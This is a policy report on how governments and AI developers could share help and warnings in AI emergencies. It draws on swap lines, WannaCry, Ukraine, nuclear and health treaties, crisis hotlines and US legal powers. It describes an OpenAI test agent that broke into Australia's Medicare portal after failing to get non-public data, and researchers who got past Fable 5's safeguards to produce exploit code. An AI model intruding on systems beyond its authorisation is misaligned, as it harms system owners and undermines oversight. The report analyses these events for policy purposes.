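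The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, responded with swap lines, which Fleming and Klagge (2010) describe in *The Federal Reserve's Foreign Exchange Swap Lines*. A foreign central bank sold its own currency to the Fed for dollars and promised to buy it back later at the same exchange rate. The foreign central bank decided which banks in its own country qualified, lent them the dollars and took the loss if one failed to repay. The Fed therefore did not have to judge the health of hundreds of foreign banks.

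An AI developer could use a similar arrangement by giving a national cyber agency a fixed amount of compute and letting the agency choose which hospitals and utilities received it. The agency would know these organizations better than a company in California would, and it would be responsible if one of them misused the model.

The Fed opened the first two swap lines on 12 December 2007, four months after the trouble began. It took nearly ten months to develop the whole system, according to Money and Banking's *The Fed Goes to War* (2020), but expanded it much faster. Three days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, the Fed added three central banks, and it added four more the following week. Within a month it had raised the total available from $67 billion to $620 billion. It then removed the limits for four of its partners. In December, foreign central banks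 were using more than $580 billion, over a quarter of the Fed's total assets.

The Fed had moved even faster after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The New Bagehot Project's *United States*, a case study of that episode, records that the European Central Bank got a swap line the next day and used it immediately. The Fed had this recent model in 2007, so the slower start probably had more to do with recognising the scale of the problem than with designing a solution.

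Fourteen central banks got swap lines from the Fed, but it refused at least seven others, including those of India, Indonesia and Iceland. Among the fourteen, the central banks of Brazil, Mexico, Singapore and South Korea needed further permission to use their lines and could draw only $5 billion at a time. *This Time Is Different?*, a study based partly on interviews with central bankers, argues that personal relationships helped determine access to the lines. Allen and Moessner (2010) instead find that countries with larger dollar shortages were more likely to receive one. These explanations are compatible, since a central banker whose country needed dollars could more easily make the case to someone who trusted him.

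The Fed also had a selfish reason to help, because a collapse abroad would have hurt the US. An AI developer's home government might similarly favour countries whose failures could spread to its own banks or hospitals. Kenya would then have the weakest claim to help of the three countries in the invented case.

The G20, a group of large economies, responded more slowly. Its leaders first met in November 2008, when central banks were already lending hundreds of billions of dollars through the swap lines. Chatham House describes how the G20 became the main forum for economic cooperation and how the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the financial system, grew out of an older forum. Critics say the G20 did little to increase the International Monetary Fund's lending capacity at the worst point of the crisis. Poorer countries also had little influence over the new rules, though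 the crisis had hurt them too.

In 2013, the Fed and five other central banks made their swap lines permanent. When the pandemic disrupted markets in March 2020, the Fed could make the existing lines cheaper, as Hoffner (2023) describes in *United States*, a study of that year's swaps.

### Stopping WannaCry

The WannaCry attack spread too fast for countries to set up anything comparable. It began on 12 May 2017 with a program that locked a computer's files, demanded payment in bitcoin and copied itself to other machines. Within a day it had infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries, according to Chatham House. In Britain it disrupted about a third of the National Health Service's hospital and care organisations, which cancelled appointments and sent ambulances elsewhere. The attack cost the health service £92 million and the world as a whole around $8 billion.

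Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at a small private security firm, stopped most of the spread that evening. He noticed that the program tried to contact an unregistered web address. He registered it to track infections and found that the program stopped spreading when it got an answer, although files that were already locked stayed locked. He thought quickly but was also lucky, because a version without that check would have continued to spread.

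Private security companies led much of the early response and exchanged information informally with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had opened only months before. The centre's expertise gave it the authority to coordinate the work. These informal contacts did not reach everyone, and some health organisations shut down their own systems as a precaution because they had received no central advice.

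The WannaCry attack would have been easier to prevent than to stop. It used a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed in March, but many organisations had not installed the update. In an AI emergency, a developer could find and fix a flaw in hours and still have little effect if hospitals took weeks to install the fix.

In December 2017, seven months after the WannaCry attack, the US, Britain and several allies publicly blamed North Korea for it. Britain centralised its response to cyber emergencies, but the attack led to very few new international arrangements. Chatham House thinks it helped governments agree that attacks on hospitals were unacceptable. That agreement had limited force. In June 2017, the same Windows flaw helped spread NotPetya, a destructive program that Western governments later attributed to Russia's military.

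### Defending Ukraine's networks

Help for Ukraine started before the Russian invasion. From December 2021, specialists from US Cyber Command worked with Ukrainians to search their networks for intruders. Hours before the first missiles on 24 February 2022, Microsoft detected new software designed to destroy data on Ukrainian computers. The company said it updated its antivirus product within three hours to recognise the software. A White House official asked Microsoft to warn Poland, the Baltic states and other European countries in case the program spread.

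Ukrainian law had generally barred the government from keeping its data on commercial cloud services. Parliament changed the law about a week before Russia's invasion, and Microsoft and Amazon helped move important records to data centres abroad. The timing mattered because an early Russian missile strike hit a government data centre. Kenya or Poland might need a similar legal change before a foreign AI developer could examine hospital records on its own computers.

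Governments and companies split the cost of Ukraine's cyber defence in a fairly improvised way. Microsoft provided most of its help for free and valued it at more than $400 million up to the end of 2023. Britain paid private contractors to protect Ukrainian agencies, under a £6.35 million programme that it kept secret until November 2022. Security firms also donated tools and threat reports, and a volunteer group, the Cyber Defense Assistance Collaborative, matched their offers with Ukrainian requests. Ten governments set up the Tallinn Mechanism to coordinate civilian cyber aid, but only in December 2023.

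Ukraine's experience with Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, shows the risk of relying on a company's goodwill. Starlink was working in Ukraine within hours of a minister's public request, and the first equipment arrived two days later. SpaceX donated some terminals, while the US, Poland and others paid for many more. In September 2022, SpaceX told the US Department of Defense that it could not fund the service indefinitely. Musk later said that the company would continue anyway, and in 2023 the department confirmed that it had a contract for the service.

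Musk also refused to extend coverage to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on Russia's fleet, because he believed doing so would make SpaceX complicit in a major escalation. There are reasonable arguments for letting a company refuse to support an attack, but Ukraine's armed forces depended on a decision by one foreign businessman, and a hospital relying on donated access to an AI model could be in the same position. A contract would help if it stated how long the service would last, what the customer could use it for and how much notice the company had to give before withdrawing it.

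### Which conditions recur

| Emergency | In place beforehand | Main coordinator | Role of private firms | Speed | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y2K | Few national programmes, a World Bank outreach scheme | A temporary centre linked to the UN | Did and paid for most repairs | Months of preparation | Better lists of critical systems, but no central body |
| Financial crisis | Close ties between central banks, swap lines from 2001 | The Federal Reserve and its partners | Borrowed dollars from their own central banks | Four months to start, days to expand | Permanent swap lines and the Financial Stability Board |
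| WannaCry | A software fix and a new British agency | Nobody internationally | Led the early response | Hours | National reforms |
| Ukraine | Allied specialists and Microsoft's existing services | No single body until late 2023 | Supplied software, cloud services and satellite links | Hours or days | The Tallinn Mechanism and paid contracts |

In their Chatham House study, Wilkinson and colleagues argue that crises can lead to lasting agreements. They emphasise four conditions: harm that affects all major powers, existing institutions, agreement about the cause, and people with enough authority to act. The financial crisis met all four. The other cases match them less closely, partly because sending help quickly requires less agreement than writing permanent rules.

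Shared harm gave countries a reason to cooperate on Y2K, because a country that repaired its own computers could still suffer if a supplier abroad had not repaired its own. Ukraine is a clear exception, since Russia's attacks harmed it far more than the countries that helped it, but those countries saw Russia as a threat to themselves. A victim with few allies could not count on similar support.

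Existing institutions usually made help faster, although the Y2K Center managed without much of a head start because its deadline was known years ahead. WannaCry is a stronger exception, since an individual with no official role did more than any government to stop it. Planning on this happening again would be unwise, and a better precaution would be to make sure that such a person knows whom to call.

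Responders also need to agree on less than governments do. Hutchins had to understand how WannaCry spread, but not who had released it. An AI developer could likewise begin repairing water utilities while governments were still arguing about who was responsible. In Ukraine, however, governments and companies wanted to help in large part because they knew Russia was responsible.

Authority matters more when help is scarce. The Y2K Center had no power to give orders and hardly needed any, because it could send the same bulletin to every country. The Fed, however, had to decide who could borrow and how much. Someone would likewise have to ration an AI developer's engineers and chips. If governments had not agreed beforehand on who would do this, the company or its home government would probably decide.

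## How one country warns another

Someone has to learn that a country needs an AI developer's engineers and chips before anyone can ration them. A warning about an AI incident usually has to pass through five steps. The developer notices that something has gone wrong, then reports it to an authority at home. Officials there compare it with a notification threshold, the agreed level of harm or danger at which one government must warn another. The other government receives the warning, then acts on it. A failure at any step can stop the warning or make it useless.

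One well-documented case from 2026 tests parts of this sequence, and it went badly. The rest of the evidence comes from nuclear and health treaties, the history of crisis hotlines, and a US-China agreement that is still mostly unimplemented.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI ran an internal test in which an AI agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, had to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

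| Date in eastern Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a flaw | 88 |
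| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's disclosure reaches the Australian public | 97 |

The breach happened on 18 June in the United States, and the email followed 83 days later. Counting to the email's Australian date gives 84 days because of the time difference.

Detecting the breach took the longest. OpenAI found it only when it reviewed what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Australia's systems also missed it, and Albanese said investigators would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

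OpenAI then waited at least 29 days before writing to anyone in Australia. It said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, but OpenAI could have sent a provisional warning first and the details later. It has since apologised for its handling of the incident. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an aggregated news report and so a weak source. The report does not establish whether Altman knew about the breach when they met.

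The email went from a company to a foreign agency without going through the company's home government. That could have saved time, but OpenAI sent it to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, and it sat there for more than 35 hours. It was about a "security vulnerability", so it probably looked like an ordinary bug report. The agency started to check it on a Friday afternoon and confirmed the flaw the following Tuesday. The notice reached the Australian Cyber Security Centre the same day, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). The national cyber coordinator, Australia's AI Safety Institute and the Prime Minister's office heard nine days after the email.

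Very little harm followed. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records, and the non-public material it saw included aggregate statistics and the names of internal files. In an attack that spread as fast as WannaCry, the nine days inside the Australian government would by themselves have been far too long.

One contact point might not have been enough either. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) lists four bodies whose websites or systems were involved, two of which belong to state governments. A national agency that received such a warning would have needed to know whom to call in New South Wales and Victoria.

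On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. One is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) by Bot Mutiny, a small website that tracks AI incidents. EconoTimes notes in *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) that this recommendation creates no duty yet and has no start date.

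A reporting duty in the developer's home country would not automatically help a foreign victim. In 2025 California passed a law that gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law's definition of an incident mostly requires injury, death or a raised risk of catastrophe, so an agent reading statistics files in Canberra would probably not qualify. Even if it did, someone in the US would have to pass the report to Australia.

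### What the nuclear and health rules require

No treaty appears to oblige one government to warn another about an AI incident. Governments have had such duties for nuclear accidents since 1986 and for disease outbreaks for much longer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put a proposal on notification to the UN Security Council in September.

The Soviet reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident on the evening of 28 April, after instruments at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. Within five months, governments negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. A country that has an accident must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and, directly or through the IAEA, any country the accident might physically affect. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then add details such as the likely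 cause, the weather and radiation measurements as they become available. Each country also names a contact point reachable at any hour. In September, OpenAI either had no comparable arrangement or did not use one.

The duty to warn applies when a release of radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could affect safety in another country. The Convention sets no radiation threshold, no deadline in hours and no penalty for failing to warn. Under the Convention, countries may choose whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons.

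In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that does not occur in nature. French specialists traced it to somewhere between the Volga and the Urals. Russia's state nuclear company denied that its plants were the source, and no country ever notified the others of a release. This looks like a breach of the duty to notify, but it is hard to prove. The levels in Europe were too low to harm anyone, so a government that knew the source could have argued that the accident did not meet the threshold for notification.

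The International Health Regulations are more exact. Governments rewrote them in 2005, after China had been slow to report SARS, a dangerous respiratory disease. National authorities have 48 hours to assess an urgent report once it reaches them. The government must then notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours if the event meets at least two of four conditions: (1) its effect on public health is serious, (2) it is unusual or unexpected, (3) there is a significant risk that it will spread across borders, or (4) there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade. For a few diseases, such as smallpox, a single case is enough to require notification.

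A version of this test for AI would have covered the Medicare case. The damage was small, but two of the answers would have been yes, because the breach may have been the first known one of its kind and similar agents could have entered websites in other countries. The time limit for giving notice would then have started in August.

However, a government can delay the 24-hour deadline by not assessing an outbreak, because the clock starts only after the assessment. The regulations partly close this gap by letting WHO act on unofficial reports and ask a government to verify them, with a first reply due within 24 hours. When COVID-19 appeared, WHO's office in China learned of it on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the website of Wuhan's health authority. WHO asked for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January. China's critics consider the two-day wait and the earlier silence in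 Wuhan breaches of the regulations, while China says it reported promptly. WHO could not have punished China even for a clear breach.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes another advantage of these systems. The IAEA has standard categories for nuclear incidents, so officials in different countries can understand a report without first agreeing on definitions. AI incidents are harder to categorize. If a cyberattack disabled the safety systems of a biological laboratory, for example, it would be unclear which specialists should receive the warning.

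### The US-China incident channel

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to create an incident channel, through which one government tells another of a serious AI incident. The White House described the agreement in a fact sheet released late on 25 September, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, quotes the fact sheet's phrase, "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The fact sheet also announced a separate dialogue on risks and benefits, to meet by November.

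China's Foreign Ministry issued a one-page statement with few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The two governments agree that there will be a mechanism for AI incidents and a dialogue in November. The Chinese statement also mentions a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries, which they had not yet signed. Neither government's account makes clear which incidents would count or what a notification would contain.

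Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, had worked on the channel with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit. On 10 November, more than six weeks after the summit, he was still describing an agreement between Washington and Beijing to create a direct line for warnings about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the dialogue to cover how each country tests advanced models before release.

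Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, the two countries would cooperate more on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, and the US had not yet published its own account when *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* appeared in The Straits Times. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The next day Trump said they could work together on safeguards.

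As of late November, neither government appears to have announced that the channel was open, which office would answer it, or what would trigger a message. It might exist in secret, but developers and cyber agencies couldn't use it to send warnings if they didn't know about it.

Experts interviewed by VOA, the US-funded broadcaster, disagreed about what would be likely to trigger a warning. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, suggested that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country would be enough. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, expected the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. If the Medicare portal had been Chinese, only Triolo's trigger would have produced a warning.

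Triolo also thinks both countries first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, since a government cannot warn the other about incidents it does not know of. He expects the line to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at an existing AI safety institution. The Treasury, which has led the American side so far, would be an odd fit for this. If an incident affected the systems that control nuclear weapons, Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, wants the warning to reach both leaders quickly.

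Even a good channel between Washington and Beijing would not directly help Canada, Kenya or Poland in the invented case. If the developer in California noticed on Sunday that someone was using its model to write the malicious software, it would need a number to call in each country, and it might not have one for Kenya. Microsoft's warnings about Ukraine in 2022 reached officials within hours largely because the company already knew them. The nuclear convention's list of contact points would be easy to copy for AI.

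### Why a government or company might keep quiet

Secrecy is often the first obstacle. A developer may not want to reveal how an unreleased model works or is tested, and a government may know about an incident only because it is spying on the attacker. Intelligence agencies also keep some software flaws secret so they can exploit them. In the Medicare case, both sides worried about timing, and government staff feared that OpenAI would make the breach public before they were ready. Triolo thinks the US-China channel will last only if each side trusts the other to protect what it learns. A warning could leave out a lot, including how the model was trained, as long as it tells the recipient which systems are at risk and what to switch off.

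A country that warns others may be penalized for it. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant of COVID-19 on 24 November 2021. Within two days Britain, the EU and the US had announced restrictions on travel from southern Africa, and South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the country was being punished for good science. Similarly, if a country reported a runaway AI agent, its developers might lose foreign customers.

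Australia may create an offence of failing to prevent an AI system from causing harm, which would give companies more reason to hide an incident. But it also expects to give companies that report in time some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics. The protection seems necessary if the penalties are large, though it shouldn't cover a company that keeps having the same accident.

A low threshold for warnings brings false alarms. Suppose one agent run in ten million led to unauthorised access. A billion runs would produce 100 reports, most of them about harmless visits to badly protected websites. Officials who received two of these a week would soon read them less carefully. Mengesha warns that false positives damage the credibility of a safety trigger and create pressure to relax it, while missed cases let harm accumulate unnoticed. A sensible compromise would be to send minor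 incidents in a weekly list and use the urgent line only for harm that is spreading or could kill people. A false alarm on the urgent line could do damage if it led hospitals to disconnect working systems.

Warnings that reveal a weakness are the hardest to send. In its email, OpenAI explained how its model had made a government server carry out instructions without a password, and anyone else who read it could have tried the same thing. HeadTopics reports that Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said AI had cut the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. If this is even roughly right, such an email could help someone attack the organisation it was meant to protect before anyone there has read it.

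Between rivals, the same details could help an attacker. If the US told China that an American agent had entered Chinese power companies through a particular flaw, it would reveal what American models can do. China would have to ask whether the agent had left anything behind, and whether the US had really sent it by accident. If Chinese engineers found the flaw in their own software and warned Washington, they would reveal a way into their own grid that stayed open until they repaired it. The sender could withhold the technical details until the repair was ready and suggest only a temporary precaution, such as disconnecting one type of device. That would be slower, but governments might agree to it.

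### Whether anyone answers

The best-known crisis line connected Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Americans took about 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed to set up a direct line in June 1963 and opened it on 30 August. It used a pair of teleprinters rather than the red telephone of popular imagination, because written messages reduced mistakes in translation and gave leaders time to think. Operators at both ends sent test messages around the clock.

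The Soviet government first used the Moscow–Washington hotline in a crisis on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The two sides exchanged about 20 messages in six days. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used the hotline to explain that the US aircraft flying towards the ship were on a rescue mission. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought that the US was joining the war. A country could similarly use an AI warning to tell another government that an intrusion is an accident before that government decides to retaliate.

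The hotline did not ensure that either side told the truth. When President Carter used it in December 1979 to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops. In 2013 the US and Russia agreed to send warnings about cyberattacks through offices that already exchanged notices about nuclear weapons. The Obama administration reportedly used this link in October 2016 to tell Russia to stop interfering in the US election, but Russia kept denying that it had interfered.

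The US-China record is worse because some calls went unanswered. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, US officials spent hours trying to reach senior Chinese officials. The two defence ministries opened a direct telephone link in 2008. But on 4 February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China's defence minister declined the US Defense Secretary's request for a call. China's defence ministry said the US had not created the right atmosphere for one.

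China has also used regular talks to show displeasure. It suspended maritime safety meetings with the US in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. Some Chinese analysts argue that emergency lines encourage the US to take more risks near China, as a seat belt might encourage a driver to speed. An AI channel could face the same objection. Relations are already uncertain, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see new US restrictions on AI chips as a threat to the recent improvement.

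A refusal to talk would matter less if warnings did not have to go through a minister. A technical office can read a written notice about malicious software and start blocking the software without a political decision to talk. Such routine contacts can continue even when relations are bad. When Russia suspended its last major nuclear arms treaty with the US in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine, it said it would continue to send notices of missile launches under a 1988 agreement. The US-China channel would probably be more likely to work in an emergency if its staff had already spent months exchanging reports on small incidents.

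## What governments can order AI developers to do

A warning does not entitle anyone to an AI developer's chips or engineers, but a government may be able to compel the developer to supply more help than it offers. Governments can also make a company stop supplying something, or let competitors cooperate without breaking competition law. In February 2026 the US government threatened to compel Anthropic to supply its models on military terms, and in June it barred foreigners from using two of them. Neither episode diverted AI development to an emergency, but they are the closest these powers have come to being tested on an AI developer. For other countries, the evidence is the text of laws written for other kinds of emergency.

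### How a US priority order works

The main US law for compelling companies to supply goods and services is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War. The government usually uses it to place priority orders, which are purchase orders that a company has to fill ahead of its other work. The Pentagon places about 300,000 a year, mostly for routine military supplies.

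Suppose a US agency wanted a developer to check the software of every American water utility. It would send an order with a priority rating, a description of the work and a delivery date. The developer would usually have to accept if it already sold that service. Commerce Department regulations normally allow 10 or 15 working days for an answer, but after a disaster an agency can demand one in as little as six hours. If the developer could not serve everyone on time, it would have to make other customers wait. It would also have to pass the rating on to its suppliers. If it rented chips from Amazon, Amazon might have to delay its own customers.

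The government pays for what it orders, and the company cannot charge the government more than it charges other customers. Customers whose orders are delayed would probably get no damages, because the Act protects companies that comply. Wilfully refusing an order is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a large developer, so the threat of prison would matter more.

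Priority orders are well established, including for software, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026). The Defense Production Act also contains broader powers to make a company accept a contract it does not want and to allocate materials, services and facilities. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War, but has rarely used it since. Before controlling how a material reaches the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that there is no less disruptive way to meet defence needs (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026).

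The government would find it harder to obtain a developer's research compute than the compute that serves the developer's customers. The regulations let a company refuse a priority order for something it produces only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. A developer could argue that this exemption covers its training cluster. If the developer rented the chips, the government could send the order to the cloud company instead, since renting out chips is that company's business. The allocation power might cover the cluster directly, but using it that way would risk a lawsuit.

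The Act excludes employment contracts, so the government cannot use it to draft an engineer, although it could order an incident-response service from a developer that sells one. The government also cannot use the Act to seize the chips, because Congress let its power to requisition property expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense notes.

Most of the Act is temporary, and those parts lapsed for several weeks in the autumn of 2025. The president signed a stopgap law on 2 September 2026 (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026). It keeps many programmes going until 11 December, and ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* lists the Act among them. A House bill would renew the Act until 2031 but allow priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill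 41–0 in April, but by mid-August the Senate had no version. Under the bill, the president would probably have to declare a national emergency before using the Act against a cyberattack, though the declaration need not take long.

### Whether an order can cover an AI model

The Act defines services broadly, covering work needed to develop or use a critical technology and work for other national defence programmes, including those that protect and restore critical infrastructure. Running an existing model for a water utility would probably qualify. President Biden used the Act to make AI companies report on their training and safety tests, but he relied on its power to gather information, and his order is no longer in force.

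It is less clear whether the government could make a developer change a model's safeguards. The question arose on 24 February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's Dario Amodei. The company would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Fortune (2026) reported that Hegseth gave the company until 5:01 pm that Friday to provide unrestricted access. If it refused, the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act or label the company a supply-chain risk, which would force military contractors to cut ties with it. Rozenshtein points out that these threats are hard to reconcile, because the Pentagon would be treating Anthropic as both a danger to national defence and essential to it.

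Anthropic refused, and the government put it on a supply-chain blacklist, according to Dawn's *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 models after US order* (2026). No order under the Act became public, so the threat did not lead to a court ruling on how far the Act reaches.

Rozenshtein thinks the answer would depend on what the government demanded. If it only wanted Anthropic to drop restrictions from the contract, the government could argue it was buying the same model on different terms, and Anthropic could reply that the restrictions were part of the product. Neither argument is decisive, though the Act's broad language on allocation helps the government. An order to retrain the model without its safeguards would look much more like a demand for a new product, and the regulations normally let companies refuse to supply something they don't sell. Such an order would also raise an unsettled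 free speech question, since training a model may count as an editorial choice. The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A judge in New York rejected one such request, although the FBI was relying on a weaker law.

In a cyber emergency, the government might not need a developer to retrain a model, because a suitable version may already exist. Anthropic, for example, offers vetted defenders Mythos 5, a version of its public model Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. A developer that sets up a trusted access programme may therefore make itself easier to compel.

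The government can also use the Act as a threat. In November, Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia* relayed a Washington Post report, based on unnamed sources, that officials had considered using it to influence who ran Nvidia. Such uses could reduce political support for the Act. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) quotes Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warning that turning it against American companies would destroy the bipartisan consensus behind it. Congress has to keep renewing the Act, which would be harder without that consensus.

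### Orders on behalf of another country

The Act's definition of national defence includes critical infrastructure assistance to any foreign nation. The president could therefore order a developer to serve Polish water utilities before its American customers. Poland could ask a US agency to sponsor such an order but would have no right to one.

Canada has a long-standing arrangement under which its defence orders can get priority from American suppliers. The Pentagon has signed security of supply arrangements with other allies, such as Britain, Australia and Japan, in which each country promises to help the other's defence orders get priority. These arrangements are mainly for military supplies, so even a Canadian hospital would not automatically benefit. Kenya, which has no such arrangement, would have to rely on a new American decision.

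US officials cannot enforce a priority order against a foreign company in its own country. It is unclear whether an order to an American developer would cover chips it rents in Norway, for instance, but the developer's American executives would have a strong reason to comply.

### Letting competitors cooperate

AI developers would normally risk antitrust prosecution if they divided hospitals and water utilities among themselves, much as the penicillin manufacturers shared their work. The Defense Production Act offers them protection through voluntary agreements.

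A government agency must first find that there is a threat to national defence or to preparations for it. It then drafts a voluntary agreement with the companies, usually after a public meeting. The attorney general consults the chair of the Federal Trade Commission and must conclude that no arrangement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the agreement's purpose. Officials attend the companies' meetings and keep records. Companies that follow the agreement have a defence if someone sues them under competition law or for breach of contract.

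The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used this procedure in the pandemic. It held a public meeting on 21 May 2020, and an agreement on making and distributing medical supplies took effect on 17 August. Companies could share information about shortages and, under FEMA's supervision, coordinate where supplies went. But the first detailed plan, for protective equipment, came only in December. The Justice Department had a quicker method. It promised to tell companies within seven days whether it would challenge a joint project, and in early April it cleared five medical distributors to work with each other and FEMA, but its letter did not protect them from private lawsuits.

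AI developers would need an agreement in place before an emergency, because even three months would be too long to wait for one. The legal basis for such agreements is stable because Congress exempted some parts of the Defense Production Act, including the section on voluntary agreements, from the Act's expiry date (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026).

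The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share information about cyber threats with each other or with the government, but only until 11 December 2026. On 1 November, 35 business associations asked Congress to keep a House provision that would extend the law to 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

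### The order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of partners for defensive work. On 12 June, it received a US export control order restricting access to the models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the US, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the order was the first known US export control on a particular advanced AI model.

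Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the order that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The order's immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

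The government had some reason to act before it was certain. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared an underlying model that Anthropic described as better than any other at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. If the safeguards had failed badly, attackers could have used those abilities while officials and the company were still talking. According to a weak source, Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*, officials saw an export control as the fastest way to limit misuse while the safeguards were repaired. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that he hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that Fable 5 could return.

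Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor, already known flaws. It also argued that withdrawing models for this reason across the industry would essentially stop new releases. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic. The company later reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same attack code. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but it named the models, so others could check the results.

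Even if the government was right to worry about Fable 5, it is hard to see why Mythos 5 had to be withdrawn too. Anthropic had deliberately given its partners a model with fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards was little evidence about those partners. The Commerce Department also conducted no interagency review beforehand. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the law did not require one.

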